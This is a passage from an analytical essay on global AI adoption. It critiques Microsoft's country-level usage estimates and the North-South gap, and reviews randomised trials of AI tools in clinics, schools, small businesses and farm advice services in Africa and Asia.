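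Many African countries have no estimate of their own. Of the 147 economies in the technical paper, 36 have too few records, so Microsoft pools them with their neighbours and gives each one the regional average. Twenty-nine of the 36 are in Africa, including Nigeria, Ethiopia, Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Nigeria and Niger therefore share an adoption rate of 8.71%, although average income in Nigeria is about two and a half times as high. That figure probably fits Nigeria better, because its much larger population is likely to supply most of the records.

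Misra and colleagues also divide each adoption rate by the share of people who are online. For Uganda the result is 66%, higher than in Singapore or the Emirates, because the calculation divides an average for all of East Africa by Uganda's own internet use, which was only about 10% in the data they used. They sensibly leave countries with pooled estimates out of this part of their analysis, but their table still shows Uganda with the highest rate in the world.

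Misra and colleagues warn that records are also sparse in Russia, Iran and parts of China. People there often reach foreign AI services through virtual private networks, which make them appear to be in another country. Anton Gorelkin, a member of Russia's parliament, questioned Microsoft's figures because the company had largely left the Russian market. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) lists Iran and Russia among the fifteen economies where use had grown fastest since June 2025, with increases of 31% and 25%, but those increases mean little with so few records.

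Microsoft also sells AI, so it has an interest in persuading governments that low adoption is a problem that investment can solve. This is a good reason to be careful with its explanations of why use rises or falls. It is less clear that this interest has biased the numbers, because the company has published its method and country data, and its world total is, if anything, too low.

### Checking the total, and the problem of China

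Microsoft's estimate that 18.8% of working-age people used AI between April and June 2026 is probably too low. About 5.4 billion people are of working age, so the estimate implies roughly a billion users. In September OpenAI said that it alone had 1.2 billion weekly users. Some of those are children or pensioners, and some people have more than one account, but Microsoft's estimate is supposed to cover a whole quarter and 19 tools, and to include people in China, which OpenAI does not serve.

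Much of the shortfall may be in China. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet use, counted more than 700 million users of generative AI at the end of June 2026, over half the population, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). A year earlier it had counted 515 million, or 36.5% of the population, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025). Misra and colleagues put China at 15.4% for roughly the same period. For late 2025, the centre's figure was 42.8%, according to the news site Huanqiu, and Microsoft's was 16.3%.

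The most popular AI app in China is reportedly Doubao, which is owned by the technology company ByteDance and has more than 100 million daily users. Microsoft's list of 19 tools omits Doubao, as well as assistants that run inside other apps, such as Yuanbao in the messaging service WeChat. The survey may overcount users, since someone who reads an AI-written answer above search results might tell an interviewer that they use AI. But this seems unlikely to explain all of a difference of more than two to one.

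China has about 23% of the South's working-age people. If the Chinese figure for late 2025 replaced Microsoft's figure for China, the South's adoption rate would rise from 14.1% to about 20%. The gap with the North would shrink from 10.6 percentage points to 4.5, and the North-to-South ratio would fall from 1.75 to about 1.2.

This estimate shows how much of the headline gap depends on a single country that Microsoft measures badly. It isn't a better estimate, because it uses a survey for that country and telemetry for the rest, and surveys might find more users in Europe and America too. The figure for the rest of the South stays at about 13%, so the people Lamanauskas is most worried about, in Africa and other poor regions, are no closer to the North than Microsoft's figures suggest.

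Other measures that compare countries also have problems. World Bank researchers used visits to ChatGPT's website per internet user, which put Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis at the top, probably because a few heavy users can raise the average in a very small country. Misra and colleagues checked their results against Google searches for "ChatGPT". They count high search interest in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama as support for their finding that people in developing countries are keen on AI. But the search data conflict with their own estimate for Sri Lanka, which is 6.2%, about half of Nepal's and among the lowest in Asia.

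Income predicts AI use well but not perfectly. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between adoption and income per head, where 1 would mean that countries rank in the same order on both. In the first half of 2025, 25.4% of working-age people in Jordan used AI, compared with 26.7% in Denmark, although average income was fifteen times as high in Denmark. Viet Nam also had a higher rate of AI use than Japan.

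The United States has more AI computing power than any other country but ranked only 21st for AI use in the second quarter of 2026, with 33.0% of its working-age population using it, according to *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Having data centres at home evidently does little to make people use AI.

### Is the gap widening?

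Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and the two later reports give four pairs of figures.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

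The gap has grown by more than a quarter in about a year, while the ratio has risen by less than 2%. In the latest quarter, AI use grew slightly faster in the South than in the North in percentage terms (5.2% against 4.7%), though rounding alone could explain the difference.

When Doreen Bogdan-Martin said in April that adoption was growing nearly twice as fast in the North, she probably meant growth in percentage points. Microsoft used almost the same words about the second half of 2025, when adoption rose by 1.8 points in the North and 1.0 in the South. Relative to its starting level, adoption grew at almost the same rate in both, by 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South.

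The gap in percentage points between two groups can widen for years even if they will end up level. New technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow while few people know about the technology, fastest when about half of those who will ever use it have started, and slow again when only the reluctant are left. If the South follows the same curve as the North some years later, and the curve is logistic, the usual mathematical version, then the number of users per non-user in the North is always the same multiple of the number in the South. In the second quarter of 2026 those numbers were 0.40 in the North and 0.19 in the South, so the multiple is about two.

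| South | North | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 | 1.90 |
| 16% | 27.6% | 11.6 | 1.72 |
| 40% | 57.1% | 17.1 | 1.43 |
| 70% | 82.4% | 12.4 | 1.18 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 1.05 |

The gap grows to about 17 points and then closes, although the delay between the two groups never changes. At today's levels of use, one would therefore expect the gap to widen even if the South were going to catch up completely, so the widening alone is weak evidence that poor countries are being left behind.

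The North-to-South ratio is more worrying, because it has risen slightly in Microsoft's figures, while on this curve it falls from the start. If the South had trailed the North by a fixed delay since early 2025, the North would have been at 27.6% when the South reached 16.2%, and the ratio would have dropped to 1.70. The North was actually at 28.8%, so the South seems to have slipped slightly further behind than the S-curve explains, though the method could easily be wrong by those 1.2 points.

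The two groups also may not end up at the same level. Misra and colleagues noticed that adoption in most rich countries was between 25% and 45%, and suggested that it might have a ceiling under current conditions. A year later France, Ireland and Norway were all close to 50%, so any ceiling is higher than that range suggested.

A third way to measure the gap is in time. The North was already at 22.9% when Microsoft's series began, so it must have passed the South's current 16.2% earlier, probably in 2024. That puts the South roughly two years behind, but it would take longer than that to reach the North's current 28.8%. The South gained 3.1 points in a little over a year, and at that pace it would need more than four and a half years. If its growth speeds up as the S-curve implies, it would need a little over three.

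The lag is perhaps the most useful of the three measures for a government. A country that gets a technology two years late may lose little, but if the lag keeps growing, firms elsewhere have time to win customers and train staff before the country's own firms start using it.

### Use among people who are online

Whether the lag will close by itself depends partly on how much of it is due to internet access. No study compares equally well-connected people, like the Danish and Malawian clerks, across many countries, but Microsoft's figures allow a rough comparison.

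In the report on early 2026, 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South use the internet. Dividing the adoption rates by these shares suggests that about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South use AI. The ratio of Northern to Southern adoption is 1.79 among all people but 1.30 among internet users. Microsoft also estimates how many people have basic digital skills, and among them the ratio is about 1.23. Internet access and digital skills therefore account for much of the divide, but Northerners with both are still more likely to use AI than Southerners with both.

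Misra and colleagues were more hopeful. They found that in the fifteen countries with the lowest internet use, among those with enough records, an average of 23% of internet users used AI, compared with 20% in the other countries. In Zambia the share was 34%. They concluded that the main obstacle in these countries is access, since people who have it are keen to use AI.

But Zambia's internet users, about a third of the population in the data Misra and colleagues used, are likely to be younger, richer, better educated and more urban than other Zambians. A fair comparison would be with the best-connected third of Danes, who probably use AI more than the average Dane. The floor in the device calculation may also raise some of the estimates. Misra and colleagues warn that people who come online later may have weaker digital skills and take up AI more slowly. If so, each new mobile mast will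 add fewer AI users than the last.

### Counting users hides how much they use it

Microsoft's measure counts anyone who has used AI, even once, so MediaPost is wrong to describe it as the number of people who use AI daily. A student who once asked ChatGPT for a birthday poem counts the same as a programmer who runs several AI agents (programs that carry out whole tasks with little supervision) all day.

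Heavy use of AI has been growing much faster than the number of users. On GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, AI agents were involved in 83,000 pull requests, or proposed changes to a program, in May 2025. By March 2026 that had risen to 2.3 million a month, about 28 times as many, according to Microsoft. Over roughly the same period, the world adoption rate, which doesn't reflect how much each person uses AI, rose from 15.1% to 17.8%.

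Microsoft doesn't break its agent figures down by country, so they don't show whether the divide in heavy use is wider than the divide in users. It probably is, because agents need far more computing than a chatbot's reply, and companies usually charge for it. For someone who earns $100 a month, a $20 monthly subscription costs a fifth of their income, on top of the data and the phone. The United States is the largest market for paid ChatGPT subscriptions, and South Korea, with about 52 million people, ranks second, ahead of India, which has over a billion more people.

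Free tools seem to spread differently. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and anyone can download and adapt the model behind it. Microsoft estimates that people in Africa use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. Price may not be the only reason, because Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted DeepSeek there. The estimate may also be less reliable because Microsoft has fewer records from Africa than from any other continent. Still, it fits the idea that many people in poor countries want AI but can't or won't pay for it.

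Even where AI use is common, much of it is light. In the Chinese centre's survey, 76.0% of users said they ask AI questions, while 37.6% use it to work on text and 32.5% to produce work summaries, minutes or slides, according to the state broadcaster 央视新闻's report *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人！最新报告发布* (2026). On these numbers, about half of people in China use AI, but only about one in six uses it to produce summaries, minutes or slides for work.

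Depth of use also has no upper limit. The share of people who use AI can't go above 100%, so the gap in users must eventually close if poor countries keep gaining. But if a company in Toronto goes from one AI agent to a thousand while a company in Lusaka stays with a free chatbot, the adoption rates of Canada and Zambia don't change.

### What 7% of African languages means

Language may also keep people with good internet connections from using AI. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) lists language and infrastructure among the main divides in Microsoft's first report on AI use. Lamanauskas's evidence was that AI tools, or the data behind them, cover only 7% of African languages.

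It is unclear which tools and which list of languages this figure refers to, and both make a large difference. Linguists usually count around 2,000 languages in Africa, but their estimates range from about 1,500 to 3,000 depending on how they distinguish languages from dialects. Seven per cent of 2,000 is 140 languages, which would be over 9% of the lowest count and less than 5% of the highest.

The share of languages a tool covers is also very different from the share of people it covers. Swahili, Hausa, Amharic, Yoruba and Oromo each have tens of millions of speakers, while many other African languages have a few thousand. A tool that worked in the 140 largest African languages would miss 93% of the continent's languages but a much smaller share of its population. Many Africans also speak English, French, Portuguese or Arabic, often because they went to school in one of these languages.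 The people AI tools exclude completely are those who speak only a small language. They tend to be poor, rural and older, and many are also offline.

The 7% figure may be too high in another way, because a translation tool can list a language and still translate it badly. A wrong dose in fluent-looking Oromo is worse for a clinic than an error message, because the nurse has no warning that anything is wrong.

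### Why AI works less well in some languages

A language model learns by predicting text, so it works best with the kinds of text most common in its training data. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, while languages of poorer countries are scarce online even when hundreds of millions of people speak them. The word for a crop disease may appear many thousands of times in a model's English training data, but only a dozen times or never in a language with little written text, which leaves the model with too few examples to learn how to use it reliably.

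Models can transfer some knowledge from one language to another. A model that has learned from English text how malaria spreads can often explain it in Swahili, though less reliably. This works poorly for subjects that people write about mainly in the local language, such as village courts or plant names.

Speakers of these languages also tend to pay more for the same work, because their text is split into more tokens, the units a model processes. Developers usually build the list of tokens by starting with single bytes, the small pieces of data that computers store text in, and repeatedly joining the pairs that occur together most often in a sample of text. Common English words end up as one token each, while a word in a language that was rare in the sample stays in several pieces. Amharic has a further disadvantage because each character of its script takes three bytes in the standard encoding,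 compared with one for an English letter.

Suppose a company charges $1 per million tokens of input to its AI model and $5 per million tokens of output. An advice service for farmers handles 100,000 questions a month. In English, each exchange takes 400 tokens of input and 300 of output, so the service pays $40 for input and $150 for output, or $190 in all. If the same exchanges take two and a half times as many tokens in the farmers' language, they cost $475. On a budget of $190, the service could answer only 40,000 questions.

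The answers would also be slower. At 60 tokens a second, an English reply would take 5 seconds to generate and the other reply would take 12.5 seconds.

Developers can reduce this penalty by including more text from small languages when they build the list of tokens. A service can also translate each question into English and translate the model's answer back, but the translation tool may itself be weak in the language. Falling prices help too, because paying two and a half times as much matters less when the bill is very small. Accuracy in languages such as Oromo is harder to fix, because lower prices don't improve it.

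### Does better language ability raise use?

Microsoft argues that language affects AI adoption, and South Korea is its best example. Adoption there rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 30.7% in the second, and the latest figure is 40.6%. Over the same years, OpenAI's models became much better at Korean. On the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 100.

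Microsoft acknowledges that better Korean was not the only change at the time. In April 2025, the month Microsoft says the improved GPT-4o reached all users, pictures made with it in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli became a craze on Korean social media. The government also adopted new AI policies later that year. No one can tell from one country's figures how much of the growth came from the model's better Korean. Korean also has plenty of written text, so its speakers were never in the same position as Oromo speakers.

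Japan is a more doubtful example. GPT-3.5 scored about 50% in Japanese on a standard test of general knowledge, 20 points below its score in English. GPT-4o cut the difference to 9 points, and on a harder version of the test, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. Japan's AI adoption rate rose by a third between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, which Microsoft partly attributes to these improvements.

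Japan's increase of a third looks large because Japan started low. Its rate rose 5.8 points, from 16.7% to 22.5%, almost exactly as much as the United Kingdom's, which rose from 36.4% to 42.2% in the same period with no language barrier to overcome. Microsoft also writes that Japan's growth in early 2026, 3.4 points, was more than three times as fast as the world's, but by its own figure the world grew 1.5 points, so Japan's growth was a little over twice as fast.

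By the second quarter of 2026, Japan had reached 24.7%, according to IT之家. This was still below the average for the Global North, even though Japan is rich and well connected and the best models had been as good in Japanese as in English for about a year. Better models may have been necessary for Japan's growth, but something other than language must still be holding it back, perhaps workplace habits.

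Microsoft makes a broader claim about Asia, where it found twelve of the fifteen economies in which AI use had grown fastest since June 2025. It cites rising scores on MMMLU, a test that puts the same questions to models in 14 languages, in support. But the main language is one of those 14 in only three of the fifteen economies: South Korea, Japan and El Salvador. The test leaves out Thai, Mongolian, Lao, Turkish, Kazakh, Vietnamese and Khmer. Models may well have improved in those languages too, but MMMLU doesn't measure this. Several of these countries also started with very low AI use. In Cambodia, a 25% increase raised it from 4.6% to about 5.7%.

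Two of the 14 languages, Swahili and Yoruba, come from sub-Saharan Africa. An average across all 14 reveals little about performance in either. If a model scored 90% in thirteen languages and 60% in Yoruba, its average would still be about 88%. Microsoft's data also can't show whether Nigerians or Tanzanians began to use AI more as models improved in Yoruba and Swahili, because it uses regional averages for both countries.

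Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* offers more direct evidence. It finds that people use AI less in countries where languages with little written text predominate, such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access. This is the right kind of comparison because it is meant to separate the effect of language from that of poverty. But Malawi has too few records for its own estimate. Its 8.91% rate in the technical paper is an average it shares with Madagascar and with Angola and Mozambique, where the official language is Portuguese.

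## Whether access to AI brings better health care, schooling and earnings

Part of Lamanauskas's argument is that using AI brings benefits, so people and countries without it lose opportunities. Trials in poorer countries only partly support this. Pupils in Sierra Leone and Nigeria learned more in lessons that used AI, but they also received computers and, in Nigeria, extra teaching. Clinicians in Kenya and Nigeria wrote better notes with AI's help, but researchers could not show that patients became healthier. An AI adviser had no detectable effect on the average small business in Kenya and seems to have harmed the weaker ones. Some of the cheapest gains may go to people who never use AI themselves, such as farmers who get a monsoon forecast by text message.

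### Access, ability and result

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) and *Development as Freedom* (1999) that the same resource gives different people different amounts of real freedom. A bicycle can get a healthy adult to a job in the next town, but it is no use to someone who can't ride and not much use to someone whose road floods for half the year. Sen called the things a person is able to do or be their "capabilities", and thought these matter more than what the person owns.

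Lamanauskas seems to mean something similar by "opportunity". A pupil has access to an AI tutor if she has a device, a connection and an account. Her ability to learn from it also depends on how well she reads, whether the tutor works in a language she knows, and perhaps whether a teacher shows her how to use it. The result is what she knows at the end of the year. A pupil who could learn from the tutor but chooses not to still has the opportunity, even if her marks never improve.

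Trials mostly measure results, because results are easier to test than opportunities. In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lottery who gets the tool, so a large difference between the groups afterwards is probably due to the tool. If people get a tool and don't benefit, something may be preventing them from turning access into a real opportunity, or the tool may not be very good.

### Clinics: better notes, but not clearly healthier patients

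The largest of the health trials took place at Penda Health, which runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to check the officers' notes as they type. It shows a green light if all seems well, a yellow one for a moderate concern, and a red one for a serious problem that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

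In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a trial with 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomly gave the AI tool to 52 clinical officers, while 51 others used the same electronic records without it. They counted outcomes such as death and unresolved symptoms as treatment failure. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

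Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the estimated fall in the odds of failure after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, with a plausible range from a 45% fall to an 8% rise. Before adjustment, the failure rate was slightly higher with AI. The adjustment could reverse the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, had 1,088 of the AI group's patients but only 401 of the other group's. If treatment fails more often at clinics like that, the AI group's overall failure rate can be higher even if the tool slightly reduces failures at every clinic.

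The trial was too small to settle the question. With about 4,700 patients in each group and a failure rate of 2%, chance could easily produce a difference of five failures per 1,000 patients, about the size of the benefit Agweyu and colleagues estimated. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial does make a large benefit at Penda unlikely, at least within two weeks of a visit.

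The notes did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI. Patients in the AI group also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics. The AI cost 4 cents per patient, not counting the computers, the records system and the people who maintain them.

### Why better notes may not mean better care

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested how much such improvements on paper matter in practice. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers saw 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. An AI model commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two versions without being told which was which. Senior academic doctors also compared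 the versions for 59 patients, using only the written records.

The academics found errors in 63% of the original plans for these patients, and the rate was about 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The doctors who had examined the same patients found a drop of less than 4 points, which could easily be due to chance. The clinic doctors also reviewed plans for the larger group of 450 patients in random order. They found something wrong with 64% of the original plans, and AI lowered that rate by less than one point.

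After reading the AI's comments, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary laboratory tests for malaria but more for anaemia and urinary infections, and they were no better at finding patients who had these conditions. They still reported after 95% of visits that the AI had helped them provide better care, so user satisfaction is weak evidence that a medical tool works.

When Abaluck and colleagues gave the AI the symptoms recorded by the doctors, its advice closed only a little more of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors', so missing information in the workers' notes explains little of its failure. The academics may also have been right about some patients. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, where the academics may have given more weight to long-term risks than the clinic doctors did. Nobody can settle this from the trial, because for ethical reasons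 the health workers' plans never determined how patients were treated.

These findings weaken the case that AI Consult improved care in Nairobi, because the evidence for that also comes from experts reading notes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an older study at Penda, has the same problem. It compared 39,849 visits, and doctors rated the records of 5,666 of them. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

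Penda also did a lot before and during that study to make the tool effective. In the first month, officers with AI left only slightly fewer serious warnings unresolved than officers who couldn't see the warnings. Managers then introduced coaching, chose an enthusiastic colleague at each clinic to help the others, and told officers how they ranked against their peers. A few years earlier, Penda had used simple decision trees, without AI, and other quality improvement efforts to raise adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. A clinic that starts from 40% might gain more from AI than Penda did, but it might also lack the managers and records that Penda relied on.

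AI models have improved a lot since 2025, which would probably help some clinics more than others. In the Nairobi trial, experts rated about 92% of the AI's most serious warnings as safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice fully in only a fifth of those cases. A better model wouldn't help much if officers ignore it. In Kano the advice itself was poor, about as likely to move a worker's tests and prescriptions away from the doctor's as towards them, so a stronger model could make more difference there.

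Patients can also use AI directly. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* describes a trial in which 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces had a consultation, either without preparation or after using a chatbot and online lessons. Those who prepared scored 2.95 on a measure of health awareness, against 2.34 for the others. Greater awareness doesn't necessarily mean better health, and the lessons may account for much of the difference.

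### Schools: real gains, with a lot of help

The evidence is more encouraging in schools. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of the Gemini chatbot with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in a randomly chosen half of the classes used Gemini in two of the four weekly lessons. They used a mode that asks pupils questions and gives hints instead of solving problems for them. The other classes had their usual lessons.

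Pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher on a maths test written by an outside firm. This gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03, which is almost no gain, to 0.49.

Google says the gain is equal to 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra learning. That is high for an average of about 15 hours of lessons with Gemini, partly because pupils in poorer countries usually learn little in a year. Dividing the gain of 0.258 standard deviations by Google's figures gives a typical year's progress of only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations. The pupils improved by a useful amount, but the gain is not equivalent to a year and a half at a good school.

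Pupils with higher starting scores gained more from Gemini. The gain was 0.195 larger for each additional standard deviation in starting score. By that estimate, a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, and one who started equally far below it gained about 0.06, though both had the same access to the tutor. Google suspects that low motivation and weak reading or digital skills limited the weaker pupils' gains, which is very close to Sen's point about the bicycle.

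The World Bank had run a similar trial in Nigeria with an older model, GPT-4. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, by De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, reports the results. First-year senior secondary pupils in Benin City volunteered for an after-school English programme, and a lottery assigned some of them to twelve 90-minute sessions in a computer lab, where teachers guided their use of the chatbot. After six weeks, these pupils scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on a test that covered English, AI and digital skills. The World Bank puts the gain in English alone at 0.24 standard deviations.

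These pupils had 18 more hours of English with a teacher than the comparison group. Ordinary lessons might have raised their scores too, so the trial can't show how much the chatbot added. The pupils were also volunteers, and the roughly half of eligible pupils who hadn't expressed interest may have been less keen or less able to stay after school.

In Sierra Leone, 69% of pupils used Gemini for at least the 12 hours requested, because their teachers built it into lessons. Google notes that take-up of new educational or development tools often stays at around 5% when use is optional. An education ministry that only gave every pupil a login could therefore achieve universal access while very few pupils learned anything from the tool.

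### Small businesses: the same advice, different results

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues tested AI with very little other support. They gave some of 640 Kenyan business owners access through WhatsApp to a business adviser based on GPT-4, and gave the others a standard business guide. On average, the AI adviser had no detectable effect on revenue or profit.

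That average combined very different results. Owners whose businesses were doing poorly at the start did nearly 10% worse with the AI, while those whose businesses were doing well may have gained more than 15%. At those rates, a shop earning $100 a month would fall to about $90, and one earning $300 would rise to about $345.

Otis and colleagues found that stronger and weaker owners differed in which of the AI's advice they chose to follow. They found no sign that the stronger owners asked better questions or got better answers. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes the owner's judgment as the deciding factor.

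Sensible advice could do harm. Suppose the AI suggests a price cut of 5% to attract customers. A kiosk that buys bread at 45 shillings and sells it at 50 would now sell it at 47.50, halving its profit per loaf, and would have to sell twice as many loaves to earn the same. A tailor who charges 1,000 shillings for a dress and spends 400 on cloth would need only about 9% more orders. An owner who doesn't know her margins might try the cut without seeing whether it suits her business.

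Some evidence suggests that AI can narrow the performance gap between more and less educated people. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve online. Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. With AI, the gap was 0.139 standard deviations, about three-quarters smaller, because the less educated group gained more.

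The type of task may explain the difference. In the online experiment, people were scored on work that the AI could help them write. The Kenyan owners had to choose among suggestions and carry them out with their own money, and the Sierra Leonean pupils had to do maths afterwards without Gemini. If so, AI narrows gaps in the work it does for people and may widen them where the result depends on how people use its help. But three experiments are too few to establish this, and the Kenyan one used a model now several generations old. A newer model might prompt a kiosk owner for her margins before suggesting a price cut.

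### Farm chatbots: few results so far

Many governments and charities hope AI chatbots will give small farmers the advice they now rarely get from visiting experts. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes prototypes in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar that answer farmers' questions by voice or text. Like health workers in Kano, most of the more than 800 users surveyed were satisfied. But the users were better educated than the average farmer, and the survey didn't test whether they grew more.

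Two trials of a chatbot called Farmer.Chat should provide better evidence. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) is a registered trial with about 3,000 farmers in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. In half of the villages, staff help farmers install the chatbot and learn to ask it questions. The trial will measure harvests and income as well as knowledge over two growing seasons, and is due to end in March 2027. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* describes the other trial, which covers 317 villages and is due to run until December 2027.

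A third trial, in 240 maize-growing villages in northern Nigeria, is narrower. Every farmer in it can use the AI tool, according to its registration, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty*. The trial can therefore show whether some ways of using the tool to explain risk lead farmers to invest more in fertiliser, but not whether they would have been better off without it.

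These chatbots will have to do better than cheaper services. *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) studied 13,675 rice farmers in the Indian state of Odisha during the randomised rollout of a telephone advice service. Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) reports that profits rose by an average of $4.50 to $13 per farmer, and by $30 to $47 in areas hit by excess rain. Once the service reached 5 million farmers, it cost less than 20 cents per farmer a year.

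### What else people were given

Trials differ in whether they tested AI alone or as part of a larger package.

| Trial | What came with the AI | What the comparison had | Did it isolate AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | Clinics with electronic records and regular audits | The same, without AI | Yes |
| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | Clinics with electronic records and a laboratory | The same worker's plan before AI advice | Yes |
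| Otis and colleagues, Kenya | A WhatsApp contact | A printed or digital business guide | Mostly |
| Cruces and colleagues, online | Nothing else | The same task without AI | Yes |
| Google, Sierra Leone | A computer for every two pupils, new lesson plans, a helper at each school | Ordinary maths lessons | No |
| De Simone and colleagues, Nigeria | A computer lab, teachers and 18 hours of sessions | No sessions | No |

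The three trials that came closest to testing AI alone in real clinics and businesses found no clear average improvement in health, on-the-spot ratings of care by doctors, or profit. The two school trials found clear gains, but pupils in both received much besides AI. In Sierra Leone, a helper at each school charged the devices before lessons and fixed technical problems. The computers and the work in pairs might also explain part of the gain there. Teacher training is unlikely to explain it, since teachers in both groups had the same training.

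This doesn't prove that AI needs a package to work. The school trials might have found gains even without one, because a maths test soon after the lessons is much easier to influence than a clinic's treatment failures or a shop's profits. To find out, researchers could give some classes computers with AI, others computers with ordinary maths software, and a third group neither.

The AI costs four cents per patient, which almost any country can afford. The package of electronic records, a laboratory and managers who check on the staff may cost far more, which puts it beyond some poor countries' budgets, and many public clinics have none of the three. If the gains depend on them, countries that already have them will benefit first, even if every country can use the same AI models.

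### A country with high use and little measured gain

In early 2025, people in Jordan used AI almost as much as people in Denmark did. If, a few years later, Jordan's statistics showed no improvement in incomes, health or schooling that anyone could attribute to AI, would that refute the claim that using AI creates opportunities?

Even useful AI can be hard to see in national figures. If a quarter of Jordan's workers each saved two hours of a 40-hour week by using AI, and spent all of that time on extra work, the country's output would rise by about 1.25%. Spread over three years, that is roughly 0.4% a year, which the effects of trade, tourism and nearby wars could easily hide.

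Another possibility is that most people use AI for things that don't raise incomes, such as jokes or birthday poems. Any enjoyment they get is a benefit, but not the one Lamanauskas was talking about. Gains and losses could also cancel out, as they may have among the Kenyan businesses. Or people may lack ability in Sen's sense, if AI gives them good advice but they don't have the money, supplies or authority to act on it.

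If the gains are real but small, the government only has to wait. If people lack the means to act on advice, more AI won't help, and the money would be better spent on what they lack. National statistics can't show which is the case, but trials like those in Nairobi and Kano can, so they are worth their cost even when the results are disappointing. If AI use were high and there was still no gain anywhere after many years and several good trials, that would be strong evidence against Lamanauskas's premise.

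### People who benefit without using AI

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy who came in with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. AI Consult flagged his high heart rate and suggested that she check his heart. She heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible defect, which a specialist confirmed and began treating. The boy may have benefited more from AI than most of its users ever will, but Microsoft's adoption figures would not include him or his parents as users.

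Governments can spread such benefits much more widely. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers by text message and WhatsApp. Farmers who plant too early can lose their seed in a dry spell, and planting too late shortens the growing season. The monsoon reached southern India early that year and then stalled on its way north. The Innovation Commission, whose University of Chicago colleagues helped with the programme, says that the forecasts predicted the pause three weeks ahead and that farmers had no other forecast of it.

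None of these farmers had to open an AI tool, or even own a smartphone. If adoption figures counted all of them as users, India's rate would rise by up to about four percentage points. So counting users can miss a large group of people who benefit from AI, and a country with low adoption may be losing less than it seems.

Nobody yet knows how much farmers in the Indian programme gained. The Innovation Commission found that weather forecasts changed farmers' behaviour in five of six randomised trials, and that the estimated benefit in four trials was $5 to $141 per farmer. Several of these trials are older than today's AI forecasts, and the benefits depend on how good a forecast is and how farmers receive it. In one Indian trial, farmers who got up to a hundred messages a month about weather, prices and crops didn't change what they did. But the programme cost only about 2.7 cents per farmer,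 so it would pay for itself if one farmer in 185 gained $5.

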